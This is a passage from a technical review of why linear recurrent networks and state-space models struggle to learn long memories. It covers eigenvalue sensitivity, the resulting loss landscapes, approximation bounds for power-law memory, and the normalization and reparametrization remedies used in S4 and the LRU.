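where a is the gain per step, μ is the part of the parameter's direct effect that is the same at every step, and ε(k) is a random part with variance σ² that is independent between steps. Starting from zero, this gives

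E[z(k)²] = μ²(1 + a + … + a^(k−1))² + σ²(1 + a² + … + a^(2k−2)).

For a < 1, both sums converge, so the sensitivity levels off. At a = 1, the coherent part grows in proportion to k and the random part in proportion to √k. For a > 1, both grow exponentially. At a = 0.99, the coherent part levels off at 100μ and the random part at about 7σ, while at a = 1 they reach 1,000μ and about 32σ after 1,000 steps.

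In the linear recurrence, the direct effect of λ at each step is the previous state. When λ is near 1, the state changes slowly, so successive states are correlated, though not identical. If the direct effects were the same size but independent, the sensitivity's second moment at λ = 0.99 would be only 2,500, a hundredth of the true value. Zhao and colleagues caution that correlated effects can change the rate of growth.

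A finite sequence also limits the divergence that Zucchet and Orvieto found for an infinite one. At λ = 1, with independent inputs, the sensitivity's second moment after T steps is about T³/3. After 1,000 steps it is about 3.3 × 10⁸, close to the value for λ = 0.999 in an infinite sequence. The limit therefore does little to reduce the sensitivity when the memory has to span most of the sequence.

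### A loss that is flat, then steep

To see what this does to training, Zucchet and Orvieto set up the simplest possible task. A student recurrence with parameter λ has to reproduce the states of a teacher with a fixed parameter λ*. Both receive the same independent inputs of variance 1, and the loss L is half the mean squared difference between their states. For real λ, their expression for the loss simplifies to

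L(λ) = (λ−λ*)² (1+λλ*) / [ 2(1−λ²)(1−λ*²)(1−λλ*) ].

With a teacher at λ* = 0.99, the loss and its slope take these values:

| Student's λ | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | −0.99 |
| 0.5 | 23.8 | −3.0 |
| 0.9 | 18.6 | −58 |
| 0.98 | 4.2 | −490 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.995 | 8.4 | 5,570 |
| 0.999 | 184 | 242,000 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.9 removes only a quarter of the loss, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes the rest. Overshooting to 0.999 raises the loss to more than seven times its value at λ = 0. Zucchet and Orvieto attribute the flat part of the loss curve to vanishing gradients and the steep part to the curse of memory.

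The sensitivity dh/dλ determines the curvature of the loss at its minimum. The second derivative of ½(h−h*)² with respect to λ is (dh/dλ)² + (h−h*)·d²h/dλ². At the optimum h equals h*, so the second term is zero and the curvature is E[(dh/dλ)²], or 251,000 at λ* = 0.99. Near the minimum, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to λ* by 1 − η × curvature. The distance shrinks only if η is below 2/curvature, which is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ here. For teachers with λ* = 0.9 and 0.999, the limits are 0.008 and 8 × 10⁻⁹. With a constant input, the limit at λ* = 0.99 drops to 2 × 10⁻⁸.

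No single learning rate suits both parts of this landscape. At a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶, a student that starts at λ = 0 needs more than 40,000 training steps to reach λ = 0.5, where its time constant is less than two time steps. At 10⁻⁴, a single update moves λ from 0.98 to about 1.03, where the recurrence is unstable.

If λ is complex, the student also has to learn the right angle. Suppose its magnitude is already correct at 0.99. An angle error of 0.02 radians, just over one degree, produces about half of the maximum loss. At 0.1 radians the loss is at 96% of the maximum and almost flat for larger errors, so a student that starts that far off has only a small gradient.

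In *Learning Recurrent Neural Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, Martens and Sutskever (2011) suspected that sensitivity hinders training, and Zucchet and Orvieto credit them with the hypothesis. Martens and Sutskever's optimizer repeatedly minimized a quadratic approximation of the loss, with a damping term that penalized large changes in the parameters. On tasks with long delays, the approximation quickly lost accuracy as the parameters moved. The optimizer then increased the damping, which made it behave more like ordinary gradient descent, and training tended to end in poor solutions that carried little or no information over long times. Martens and Sutskever proposed that some small changes in the parameters cause large and highly nonlinear changes in the hidden states, because the same matrix is applied up to hundreds of times in a row.

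The teacher-student example shows the same effect. A parabola with the correct curvature at λ* = 0.99 predicts a loss of 12.6 at λ = 0.98, where the true loss is 4.2, and a loss of 10.2 at λ = 0.999, where the true loss is 184. The recurrence is linear in its state but not in λ, and the quadratic approximation fails by the time λ has moved about 1−λ.

Martens and Sutskever responded with *structural damping*, a second penalty on how far an update moves the hidden states. In the one-number recurrence, a small change δ in λ moves the state by about δ·dh/dλ. If the penalty is the squared error, its average is proportional to δ²·E[(dh/dλ)²], so it most restricts changes to the parameters that the state is most sensitive to. They found it necessary for robust performance on all their long-delay problems at 100 steps and beyond.

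### Dense and orthogonal matrices

When the state is a vector and h(t+1) = Ah(t) + x(t+1), with A = PΛP⁻¹, changing an entry of A changes P, P⁻¹ and the eigenvalues in Λ. P⁻¹ maps the input to the modes and P maps the modes back to the state, so changing either one affects the state through inputs that the recurrence has filtered once, while changing the eigenvalues affects it through inputs filtered twice. Zucchet and Orvieto concluded that the effect through the eigenvalues dominates as the eigenvalues approach 1 in magnitude.

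A dense matrix spreads this sensitivity over all its entries. For example, the matrix with rows (0.745, 0.245) and (0.245, 0.745) has eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.5. Raising any one of its four entries by a small amount raises the larger eigenvalue by half that amount. The slow mode has a typical sensitivity of about 500 to its own eigenvalue, so its sensitivity to each of the four entries is about 250. In diagonal form, the same system has two parameters, with sensitivities of about 500 and 1.7.

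Concentrating the problem in one parameter helps optimizers that choose a separate step size for each parameter. In dense networks, by contrast, Martens and Sutskever found that rescaling parameters individually gave no substantive benefit, and they suspected that individual parameters in recurrent networks don't differ greatly in scale.

The argument about the eigenvalues assumes they stay distinct. When they cluster near 1, the state also becomes sensitive to the couplings between modes. If mode j leaks slightly into mode i, the resulting change in mode i is the input filtered once with λⱼ and once with λᵢ. For λᵢ = 0.99, the second moment of this sensitivity is about 200 if λⱼ = 0.5, but 84,000 if λⱼ = 0.98. A dense network with many long memories therefore has many more sensitive directions than eigenvalues.

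Orthogonal matrices, a common remedy for vanishing and exploding gradients, do not solve this problem. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector and all its eigenvalues have magnitude 1, so a linear recurrence that uses one neither shrinks nor enlarges gradients over any distance. But Zucchet and Orvieto remark in passing that its weights may still be hard to learn.

Making the recurrent matrix orthogonal fixes the magnitudes of its eigenvalues, but gradient descent still has to find their angles, and the state remains sensitive to those angles. For example, a matrix that rotates the plane by an angle θ has rotated an input by kθ after k steps. An error of 0.001 radians in θ therefore becomes an error of a full radian for an input from 1,000 steps ago. With independent inputs, the second moment of the state's sensitivity to θ grows in proportion to T³, just as it does for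 λ = 1.

### Easy to estimate but hard to learn by descent

High sensitivity also makes λ easier to estimate, because when a small change in λ has a large effect on the state, observations of the state contain a lot of information about λ. Suppose someone knows the inputs and measures the state of a recurrence with λ = 0.99 for 10,000 steps, with independent measurement noise of variance 1. A good estimate of λ then has a standard error of about 1/√(10,000 × 251,000) = 0.00002. The same curvature that forces a small learning rate makes this estimate precise.

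*Learning Without Mixing* (Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues, 2018) studies the system X(t+1) = aX(t) + η(t), where η is random noise and the observer sees X directly. It shows that the least-squares estimate of a from T steps has an error of order √((1−|a|)/T), which shrinks as a approaches 1. When a is within about 1/T of 1, the error is of order 1/T. When a is above 1, the system is unstable and its gradients explode, but the error falls exponentially with T, so these systems are the easiest to estimate.

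The reason is that past noise accumulates in a slowly decaying system and makes the state large compared with the fresh noise at each step, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio. Simchowitz and colleagues extended the result to matrices and proved that, over much of the stable range, no estimator can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

According to *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024), the rate for the squared error improves as ρ, the norm of the matrix, tends to 1. Many earlier proofs had suggested the opposite because they treated samples as nearly independent only when they were far enough apart, and that distance is long in a slowly decaying system. The paper says this reasoning would inflate the squared error by a factor of 1/(1−ρ).

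But least squares avoids the difficulty of descent by predicting each state from the previous *observed* state, so the estimate of a is applied only once in each prediction. The loss is a parabola with curvature E[X²], about 50 at a = 0.99 instead of 251,000, and its minimum has a closed form. A layer inside a neural network can't be fitted this way, because the training data do not specify what its hidden state should be.

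The precision that a long memory requires also rises faster than the precision of the estimate. For a stable system, the standard error is roughly √((1−a²)/T). With 10,000 observations this gives:

| a | Standard error | Error as a share of 1−a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0044 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 0.0014 | 14% |
| 0.999 | 0.00045 | 45% |

The time constant is about 1/(1−a), so the last column approximates the relative error in the time constant. In this setting, a longer memory makes the parameter a easier to estimate but the time constant harder to estimate. Simchowitz and colleagues acknowledge that control applications may need error measures that vary between modes.

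Noise can also make a large gradient uninformative. In a long forecast, the error at a distant step contains signal, which the model could learn to predict, and noise, which it could not. Backpropagation multiplies both by the same product of Jacobians, so it amplifies them together. Zhao and colleagues tested this in a linear system where they could measure both. Gradients from later steps were larger but had a lower signal-to-noise ratio, and beyond 24 steps each further step added more noise than signal.

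They then weighted the backward contributions inside the network by their estimated reliability. This reduced forecast errors by 5 to 14% on the four datasets where the system's own history was most informative. On a dataset that depended mainly on outside inputs, it raised the error by 8%, apparently because the method treated predictable variation as noise. How informative the sensitivity is therefore depends on the noise in the error, and estimating that noise requires further assumptions.

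Even without noise, gradient descent converges slowly when modes differ in their time constants. A single λ could be found by trying many values, but a network has to adjust many eigenvalues at once, and the most sensitive one limits a shared learning rate. If one mode has λ = 0.999 and another has λ = 0.5, the curvatures are 2.5 × 10⁸ and about 3. At the largest stable rate for the slow mode, the fast mode needs about 42 million steps to reduce its error by a factor of e.

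Hardt, Ma and Recht (2016), in *Gradient Descent Learns Linear Dynamical Systems*, nevertheless proved that gradient descent can succeed. Their method uses the inputs and noisy outputs, but not the state, and runs stochastic gradient descent with a projection that keeps the parameters in a permitted set. With N sequences of length T, a state of n numbers and output noise of variance σ², its expected error exceeds the best possible error by at most order √((n⁵ + σ²n³)/(TN)).

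Hardt and colleagues restrict training to a set of parameters that excludes many systems with long memory. They train the coefficients of the characteristic polynomial zⁿ + a₁zⁿ⁻¹ + … + aₙ, whose roots are the eigenvalues, and require the real part of q(z) = 1 + a₁z + … + aₙzⁿ to exceed the magnitude of its imaginary part everywhere on the unit circle. Under this condition, the gradient of an idealized version of the loss vanishes only at the optimum. When the state is a single number, q(z) is 1 − λz and the condition reduces to |λ| < 0.71, which gives a time constant of less than three steps. Simchowitz and colleagues call the assumptions fairly restrictive and add that the guarantee degrades polynomially in 1/(1−ρ), where ρ here is the largest eigenvalue magnitude.

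A system with more states can satisfy the condition and still have long memory if its eigenvalues are spread out. For example, the recurrence h(t) = 0.7h(t−100) + x(t) satisfies it. Its 100 eigenvalues have magnitude 0.996 and are evenly spaced around a circle. The factor 0.7 acts on an input only once every 100 steps, so few of its effects add up. A system with all its eigenvalues at 0.99 does not satisfy the condition.

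Hardt and colleagues use the same freedom to learn systems that violate the condition. They give the student more states than the teacher has, which leaves the best achievable outputs unchanged but alters the loss landscape. The one-number recurrence with λ = 0.99, for instance, is equivalent to

h(t) = 0.99³⁵ h(t−35) + x(t) + 0.99x(t−1) + … + 0.99³⁴ x(t−34).

The feedback factor is now 0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.703, just inside the permitted range. The second moment of the sensitivity to this factor falls from 251,000 to about 290. But the system has to store 35 numbers instead of one, and at λ = 0.999 the same construction needs 347.

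## How many states a slowly fading memory requires

The teacher in the previous section was a linear recurrence, so a student with the right eigenvalue could match it exactly. Many dependencies fade more slowly than any exponential, for example as a power of the elapsed time, and a linear recurrence can only approximate these by combining several modes. Li, E and colleagues (2020), in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied how many modes this takes. The curse of memory, in their original sense, is that stable recurrent models can efficiently approximate only targets whose memory fades exponentially.

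### Memory as a sum of exponentials

Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of past inputs:

y(t) = ρ(0)x(t) + ρ(1)x(t−1) + ρ(2)x(t−2) + …

The weights ρ(k) make up the *memory function* of the target. A linear recurrence with m modes, whose output is a weighted sum of those modes, has the memory function

ρ̂(k) = c₁λ₁^k + c₂λ₂^k + … + c_m λ_m^k.

Approximating the target therefore means fitting ρ with m exponentials. If no input exceeds 1 in magnitude, the largest possible error in the output is the sum of |ρ(k) − ρ̂(k)| over all k. Li and colleagues used this worst-case measure in continuous time, with integrals in place of sums and e^(−wt) in place of λ^k.

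No finite sum of decaying exponentials can follow a power law forever. For example, 0.99^k falls below 1/k² for good after about 1,450 steps. But Li and colleagues proved that stable linear recurrences with enough modes can approximate any target whose weights have a finite total magnitude, so the curse concerns how many modes the approximation needs.

### Fitting 1/k²

A single exponential cλ^k has two adjustable numbers, c and λ, so it can match the target 1/k² at two lags, say T/2 and T. The target falls by a factor of 4 between them, so λ^(T/2) = 1/4, which gives λ = 0.707 for a horizon of T = 8 and 0.9965 for T = 800. Similarly, r exponentials can match the target at 2r equally spaced lags up to T. Their eigenvalues come from Gaussian quadrature, a standard numerical integration rule, because 1/k² is the integral of x^(k−1)·ln(1/x) from 0 to 1.

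| Horizon T | Largest λ, 1 exponential | Largest λ, 2 exponentials | Largest λ, 4 exponentials | Weight at lag 1 with 4 exponentials (target: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.707 | 0.776 | 0.849 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.966 | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.085 |
| 800 | 0.9965 | 0.9975 | 0.9984 | 0.0011 |

A tenfold longer horizon brings the largest λ about ten times closer to 1, because a power law has the same shape at every scale. Multiplying every lag by ten only divides 1/k² by 100, so the old fit still works once λ^(1/10) replaces each λ.

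The last column shows that four exponentials stretched over a long horizon miss the recent past. Spacing the time constants geometrically gives a better fit. Multiplying an exponential by k² turns it into a bump that peaks at two time constants, and the fit is good wherever the bumps add up to a constant. If each time constant is four times the one before, the sum varies by about 4% either way, and if the factor is two, it varies by less than 0.01%. At a spacing of four, extending the horizon by a factor of 1,000 takes only five more modes.

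### How the number of states grows

*A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three types of result about a class of models. Universality results show that large enough models can approximate every target of a given kind. Rate results bound the error for a given model size. Inverse results identify the properties a target must have if it is easy to approximate.

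The rate result of Li and colleagues covers targets that fade exponentially. Feed the target a constant input that switches on at time 0, and call its response y(t). The derivative of this response is ρ. Suppose the first α+1 derivatives of y all fade faster than e^(−βt), and γ bounds their size after rescaling by e^(βt) and powers of β. Then some recurrence with m states has an error of at most

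C·γ·d / (β·m^α)

where d is the number of input channels and C depends only on α. The error falls faster with m when the target is smoother.

For a target that behaves like ρ(t) ≈ t^(−(1+ω)) at large t, no positive β satisfies the condition. A smaller ω means a longer memory. Li and colleagues handled this case by cutting ρ off at a time T and approximating the rest. Their bound on the total error is proportional to

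T^(−ω) + (ω/m)·T^(1−ω).

The first term comes from the discarded tail, so an error of ε requires T to be about ε^(−1/ω). The second term then requires on the order of ω·ε^(−1/ω) states. Ignoring constants, an error of ε = 0.01 requires 100 states at ω = 1, 5,000 at ω = 1/2 and 25 million at ω = 1/4.

This is the basis for the claim that long memory takes exponentially many neurons, but it is only an upper bound. Li and colleagues left the matching lower bound to future work and pointed to earlier results in which the number of terms grows only as log(1/ε) when ω is fixed. For an exact power law, their bound is very loose. At ω = 1/4 and ε = 0.01, the horizon T is 10⁸ steps. Fewer than 20 states, each with a time constant four times the previous one, can follow the power law to within a few per cent over that range.

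### Training that stalls

Li and colleagues also proved a result about training on a different kind of target, whose memory function is the sum of a short-term part, which the model can represent well, and a bump at a long delay D. They assumed that the input is white noise, the recurrence is diagonal, and training starts with the short-term part already approximately right.

The remaining error is then concentrated at lags near D. In the gradient for a mode with decay rate w, the error at lag t carries the factor t·e^(−wt). With w = 0.1, this factor is 0.0045 at a lag of 100 and 4 × 10⁻⁷ at a lag of 200, so the slope of the loss is almost zero even though the loss is still large. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent needs time of at least order e^(cD)/D², for some positive constant c, to change the loss noticeably.

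In experiments, a linear network learned a sum of exponentials quickly but spent a long time on a plateau when the target was an Airy function, which oscillates for a long time before it decays. A tanh network trained with the Adam optimizer also stalled on data from the Lorenz 96 system, a standard test case in chaotic dynamics. This slowdown is a form of the vanishing gradient, because the model's current modes are too short to carry the error back over long time spans. The theorem assumes that the modes are short when training begins, so it does not cover networks that already have slow modes at that point.

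### What a fixed tolerance rules out

The strongest form of the approximation curse is an inverse result that depends on a condition called stable approximation. Wang, Li and Li (2023), in *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider a sequence of ever wider networks whose error on a target goes to zero. For each width, they take the worst error that results from changing the weights by at most β. The approximation is *stable* if, in the limit of large width, this worst error varies continuously with β from zero up to some fixed β₀. Small changes to the weights must therefore cause only small changes in the output, and the size of the weight change that the network tolerates must not shrink to zero as the network gets wider.

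In a linear network, dh/dt = Wh + Ux, adding β to every diagonal entry of W raises the real part of every eigenvalue by β. If an eigenvalue has real part −0.01, an increase of more than 0.01 makes the network unstable and its error unbounded. To tolerate changes of up to β₀, the network needs every eigenvalue to have a real part of at most −β₀, so every mode decays at least as fast as e^(−β₀t). Any target that networks with bounded weights can approximate with this tolerance must also decay at least that fast. Li, Han, E and Li published a theorem of this kind for linear networks in 2022.

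Wang and colleagues extended this result to networks of the form dh/dt = σ(Wh + Ux + b), where σ is tanh or a similar bounded function. They define a nonlinear target's memory function as the rate at which its output is changing at time t after a constant input switches on, divided by the size of that input. Suppose such networks can stably approximate a target, with uniformly bounded weights and with perturbed memory functions that all decay at a common rate. Then the target's memory function decays faster than e^(−βt) for every β below β₀. The proof relies on the network behaving like a linear one near its resting state.

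The nonlinearity therefore does not remove the restriction, but the theorem does not cover latching. With σ = tanh, such a network can rest only where Wh + Ux + b = 0. If W is invertible, this is a single point, so the network lacks the two resting states of the 1994 neuron. The definition of memory would also not count a latched bit, because a latching neuron settles exponentially fast under a constant input. Its memory function is therefore short, even though it keeps the bit after the input ends.

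Wang and colleagues trained tanh networks on a target whose memory faded as 1/(t+1)^1.5. The networks took 1,000 passes through the data to approximate this target, compared with about 10 for targets with exponential memory, and their tolerance to weight changes shrank as they grew. Wang and colleagues also generated random networks with 256 hidden units as targets and kept those that smaller networks could approximate stably. All the targets they kept had exponentially decaying memory.

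*State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* (Wang and Xue, 2023) proves that a stack of five state-space layers can approximate any continuous, causal relationship between sequences of a given length. The number of hidden units grows in proportion to the sequence length in one of the paper's constructions, but does not depend explicitly on the length in another.

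They also proved that the memory function of any stable stack decays exponentially. If the input to a layer approaches its final value exponentially fast, so does the output of the linear recurrence. A nonlinearity of bounded slope preserves this, so the same argument applies to the next layer. The two theorems are compatible because the universality theorem concerns finite sequences, while the decay theorem concerns the limit as time goes to infinity.

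The decay theorem is a weak limit in practice because it guarantees a positive decay rate but puts no lower bound on it. Even a mode with λ = 0.99999 decays exponentially. Wang and Xue omit the stability condition when they summarize the curse of memory, which implies that any target linear recurrent networks can approximate must fade exponentially. Taken literally, this contradicts the universality theorem of Li and colleagues, which covers power-law decay.

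### Matching bounds for a power law

Song (2026), in the preprint *The Cost of Long Memory*, gives matching upper and lower bounds for one target. The task is to predict the next value of a stationary process from its past. The best possible forecast weights the value from j steps back by c·j^(−α), with α > 1. Song measures how much a model's mean squared forecasting error exceeds that of the best forecast. If the process's power is neither zero nor infinite at any frequency, this excess is within constant factors of the sum of squared errors in the weights.

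Song proves that the smallest excess error r linear states can achieve is exp(−Θ(√r)), where Θ(√r) lies between two constant multiples of √r. The number of states needed for an excess error of ε therefore grows as log²(1/ε), so squaring the error, say from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, takes roughly four times as many states.

The upper bound uses geometrically spread modes like those that fit 1/k². To keep the relative error below η up to lag L, this construction needs on the order of log(1/η) × (log L + log(1/η)) modes, ignoring smaller terms. Beyond L the model's weights are zero, which adds an error of order L^(1−2α). Balancing the two errors makes log L proportional to log(1/η), so the number of modes grows as log²(1/η).

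To prove the lower bound, Song arranges the model's weights b(1), b(2), … in a matrix with b(i+j−1) in row i and column j. A model with r states has b(i+j−1) = uᵀA^(i−1)·A^(j−1)v, a product of two vectors of length r, so the matrix has rank at most r. For a power law, the singular values of the corresponding matrix fall only as fast as exp(−C√r), by a theorem of Widom. A matrix of rank r cannot reproduce the singular values after the first r, so an error of the stated size remains.

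Letting the recurrence depend on the current input does not improve the rate in Song's benchmark. If the inputs are independent and Gaussian and the update is affine in the state, the linear part of the prediction is the same as for a fixed recurrence that uses the average transition matrix. The squared-logarithm rate also holds for fractionally integrated processes, a standard statistical model of long memory, though the constants depend on how strong the memory is.

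### Why the two growth rates are compatible

Song's squared logarithm describes how the number of states grows as the accuracy increases and the exponent of the power law stays fixed. Li and colleagues instead fix the accuracy, and their count grows exponentially as the exponent approaches the value at which the total weight becomes infinite. Their count is an upper bound for a broad class of targets that need to follow a power law only at large times, so it does not show that any particular target requires that many states.

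The error measures differ as well. The single exponential that minimizes squared error for 1/k² from k = 1 onwards has λ ≈ 0.28. It leaves only 0.6% of the sum of squares unexplained, but its absolute errors add up to about 19% of the total weight. Squaring makes the many small weights in the tail count for very little. The tail beyond lag T contributes about 1/T to the absolute sum and about 1/(3T³) to the sum of squares.

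The inverse theorems assume a fixed tolerance to changes in the weights, while Song's bounds for linear states do not. Song's construction lets the eigenvalues move as close to 1 as needed for the target accuracy, and its slowest decay rate shrinks in proportion to 1/L. A logarithmic number of states is therefore enough only if the distance to the stability boundary can shrink as a power of the error.

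Song proves that a similar requirement applies to nonlinear recurrences. Suppose the Jacobian of the update has norm at most κ < 1 everywhere, and the derivatives of the input and output maps are bounded. An input from j steps ago must then pass through j−1 contractions, so its linear effect on the prediction is at most a constant times κ^(j−1). To reach an excess error of ε on the power-law target, the margin must satisfy

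−ln κ ≤ C·ε^(1/(2α−1))·log(e/ε)

for small ε. With α = 2, reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 shrinks the permitted margin by a factor of about ten, apart from the logarithm. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it does not cover recurrences that expand differences in some states. The latching neuron is one of these, since its slope at zero is 1.25.

Song's experiments separate the effect of the margin from that of the power law. A diagonal state-space model with a fixed bound on its eigenvalues left 1.1% of the variance unexplained on a power-law target and about 0.0007% on an exponential target that decayed at exactly the bound. On a slower exponential it left 4.5%, and adding states did not help. So an exponential that decays more slowly than the bound allows can be harder to fit than a power law. As the bound moved towards 1, the diagonal model kept improving on the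 power-law target, while a gated network stopped improving. The longest memory in these tests was 64 steps, so they illustrate the theorem but do not test its limiting behaviour.

### Where the two curses meet

The approximation and sensitivity curses can occur separately. A target with a single eigenvalue of 0.999 needs only one state, so it poses no approximation problem, but the state's sensitivity to that eigenvalue still has a second moment of 2.5 × 10⁸ with independent inputs. A slowly fading target poses both problems, because approximating it more accurately requires eigenvalues closer to 1, where the state is most sensitive to them.

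The slow modes of a power law remain sensitive to errors in λ even though they enter the output with small weights. In a fit to 1/k², a mode with a time constant of 1,000 has a weight of about 10⁻⁶, and the second moment of the output's sensitivity to its λ is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. But the fit must be very accurate at that range, because the squared values of 1/k² beyond lag 1,000 add up to only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. To keep the error below that level, λ must be correct to within about 0.001, which is the same size as 1−λ. At a time constant of 10,000, the permitted error in λ is ten times smaller. If λ rises above 1, the output diverges however small the mode's weight is.

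Wang and colleagues describe the same conflict in terms of stability. The eigenvalues have to approach the stability boundary to fit the target, but they have to stay away from it if the network is to tolerate changes in its weights. They point out that this conflict depends on which parameters are trained. If a network computes its recurrent weights from other parameters through a function that always gives stable eigenvalues, a small change in those parameters cannot make the network unstable.

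## Input normalization and eigenvalue reparametrization

A network can compute λ from another variable ω and train ω instead. The recurrence can still produce the same states, but a training step now moves λ by a different amount. Zucchet and Orvieto combine this *reparametrization* with a factor γ on the input, which keeps the state from growing as λ approaches 1:

h(t+1) = λ(ω)·h(t) + γ(λ)·x(t+1).

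### Cancelling the growth

With independent inputs of variance 1, the state's second moment is γ²/(1−λ²), so setting γ = √(1−λ²) makes it 1 for every λ. This also reduces the second moment of the sensitivity from (1+λ²)/(1−λ²)³ to (1+λ²)/(1−λ²)², but at λ = 0.99 it is still 5,000.

Reparametrization cancels the other two factors of 1−λ² in the denominator of the sensitivity's second moment. If λ = exp(−exp(ω)), the chain rule multiplies the sensitivity by dλ/dω, which has magnitude λ·|ln λ|, or about 1−λ when λ is near 1. Since 1−λ² is then about 2(1−λ), the second moment approaches 2/4 = 0.5.

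| λ | Neither | γ only | Reparametrization only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 264 | 50 | 2.4 | 0.451 |
| 0.99 | 251,000 | 5,000 | 25 | 0.495 |
| 0.999 | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 500,000 | 250 | 0.4995 |

Substituting the formula for λ into τ = −1/ln λ gives τ = e^(−ω), so ω is minus the logarithm of the time constant. Changing ω by 0.01 changes the time constant by about 1%, whether that constant is ten steps or ten thousand. The formula also keeps λ between 0 and 1, so training cannot make the recurrence unstable.

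The reparametrization helps even with Adam, an optimizer that keeps the size of each parameter's update close to the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, one Adam update to λ can move it from 0.999 to the stability boundary, whereas an update of the same size to ω changes the time constant by 0.1%.

The table treats γ as a constant when differentiating, which automatic differentiation software allows. If the gradient includes the dependence of γ on λ, the sensitivity is smaller, because raising λ also lowers γ. The second moment of the sensitivity is then 1/(1−λ²)², or about 2,500 at λ = 0.99, and reparametrization reduces this to 0.25.

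### An ideal parametrization and what it assumes

Zucchet and Orvieto turned the requirement of a constant sensitivity into a differential equation for λ(ω):

γ(λ)² · λ′(ω)² · E[(dh/dλ)²] = 1

where the expectation is that of the recurrence without γ. For independent inputs, this gives λ′ = (1−λ²)/√(1+λ²). The square root only varies between 1 and 1.41, so they dropped it and obtained λ = tanh ω. If the gradient includes the dependence of γ on λ, this solution is exact.

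The effect on the teacher-student task is dramatic. With γ in both student and teacher, the loss is 1 − γγ*/(1−λλ*). Substituting λ = tanh ω and λ* = tanh ω* simplifies it to

L = 1 − 1/cosh(ω−ω*).

The loss now depends only on the distance between ω and ω*, so its curve has the same shape for every teacher. For a teacher at λ* = 0.99, the loss is 0.44 at λ = 0.9 and 0.43 at λ = 0.999, where the original loss was 184. A learning rate of 1 is stable for every teacher, and ten steps of gradient descent take a student from λ = 0 to 0.99. The curve is still flat far from the minimum, and at λ = 0 the slope's magnitude is 0.14 for the teacher at 0.99 and 0.014 for one at 0.9999.

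All of this assumes independent inputs. Correlated inputs accumulate in the state, and √(1−λ²) does not shrink them enough. At λ = 0.99, the usual γ and λ = exp(−exp(ω)) give these second moments:

| Input | State | Sensitivity to ω |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.495 |
| Autocovariance 0.9^Δ | 17 | 9.3 |
| Constant | 199 | 197 |

As λ approaches 1, the values in the middle row level off at 19 and 9.5 because the correlations decay over about ten steps. For a constant input, the values keep growing in proportion to the time constant. The right factor for a constant input is γ = 1−λ, but with independent inputs it would reduce the state's second moment to 0.005.

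The best parametrization depends less on the data than the best γ does. For a constant input and γ = 1−λ, the differential equation becomes λ′ = 1−λ, which again makes ω a logarithm of the time constant, up to sign. The choice of γ is therefore the main obstacle to a universal recipe. *RotRNN* (2024), which builds its recurrence from decaying rotations, also computes the expected size of the LRU's state, assuming white-noise input.

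γ also scales the errors propagated back to the input. These errors can be correlated differently from the inputs, so a γ that normalizes the forward pass may not normalize the backward pass. With independent inputs and the same error at every step, the forward second moment is 1 while the backward one is 199. Zucchet and Orvieto consider perfect normalization unrealistic but found that partial normalization helps.

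### The angle remains sensitive

A complex eigenvalue λ = re^(iθ) has an angle as well as a magnitude, and input normalization and eigenvalue reparametrization control only the sensitivity to the magnitude. With γ = √(1−r²) and independent inputs, the second moment of dh/dθ is r²(1+r²)/(1−r²)², which is 4,900 at r = 0.99 and 499,000 at r = 0.999.

The LRU trains the logarithm of θ, which allows finer tuning near zero, as *Online learning of long-range dependencies* points out. This parametrization multiplies the second moment by θ². At r = 0.99, the second moment falls to about 5 for θ = π/100, but only to about 3,000 for θ = π/4. At any fixed angle, the sensitivity still diverges as r approaches 1.

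To keep the sensitivity constant, the angle's parametrization has to depend on the magnitude:

θ = ω · (1−r²) / (r√(1+r²)).

At r = 0.99, one unit of ω is then 0.014 radians. This rescaling flattens the loss around the correct angle but increases the distance to it in ω. The angles from 0 to π span 220 units of ω at r = 0.99 and about 2,200 at r = 0.999, while time constants from 1 to 1,000 span only 7 units of the logarithmic variable. A long memory can distinguish many angles, and rescaling doesn't reduce their number.

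Zucchet and Orvieto tried this parametrization on a teacher with r = 0.99 and θ = π/100. The student started at the teacher's magnitude but at θ = π/4, and they trained it with Adam for 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. They concluded that reducing the sharpness near the optimum makes the loss flatter elsewhere and makes optimization impossible. The number of steps may explain part of this result, because at that magnitude the student has to move ω by 53 units, and Adam can move it only about 50 in 50,000 steps.

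They suggest that the difficulty of learning angles may be why several recent models, including Mamba, use real eigenvalues.

### Both remedies in S4's discretization

S4 and related models get both input normalization and eigenvalue reparametrization from the step size Δ. For a real mode, λ = exp(Δa), and its derivative with respect to log Δ is λ·ln λ, as in the double exponential. These models usually train Δ through an exponential or through the softplus function log(1+e^w), which is close to e^w when Δ is small. They often also pass the real part of a through a positive function, which has a similar effect.

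The discretization also multiplies the input by about Δ. Orvieto and colleagues compare this factor to γ because it prevents the state from blowing up, but it scales like 1−λ, while γ is √(1−λ²). With a = −1/2, a constant input of 1 drives the state to about 2 for any Δ. With independent inputs, the state's second moment is about Δ, so it shrinks as the memory lengthens. At Δ = 0.001, the LRU's γ is about 32 times as large as S4's factor. The smaller factor suits a signal that changes little from one sample to the next.

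For a complex mode, Δ also multiplies the angle, so halving Δ doubles the time constant and halves the angle. This coupling resembles the magnitude-dependent parametrization that made learning harder in the teacher-student task. S4 relies less on learning its angles because its initialization already spreads them over a useful range.

Orvieto and colleagues tested whether sharing Δ is necessary. They gave the recurrence and the input factor separate parameters with the same initial values, and performance did not drop. They concluded that the benefits come from the normalization and initialization that discretization provides, not from the continuous-time interpretation.

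### Building the LRU one change at a time

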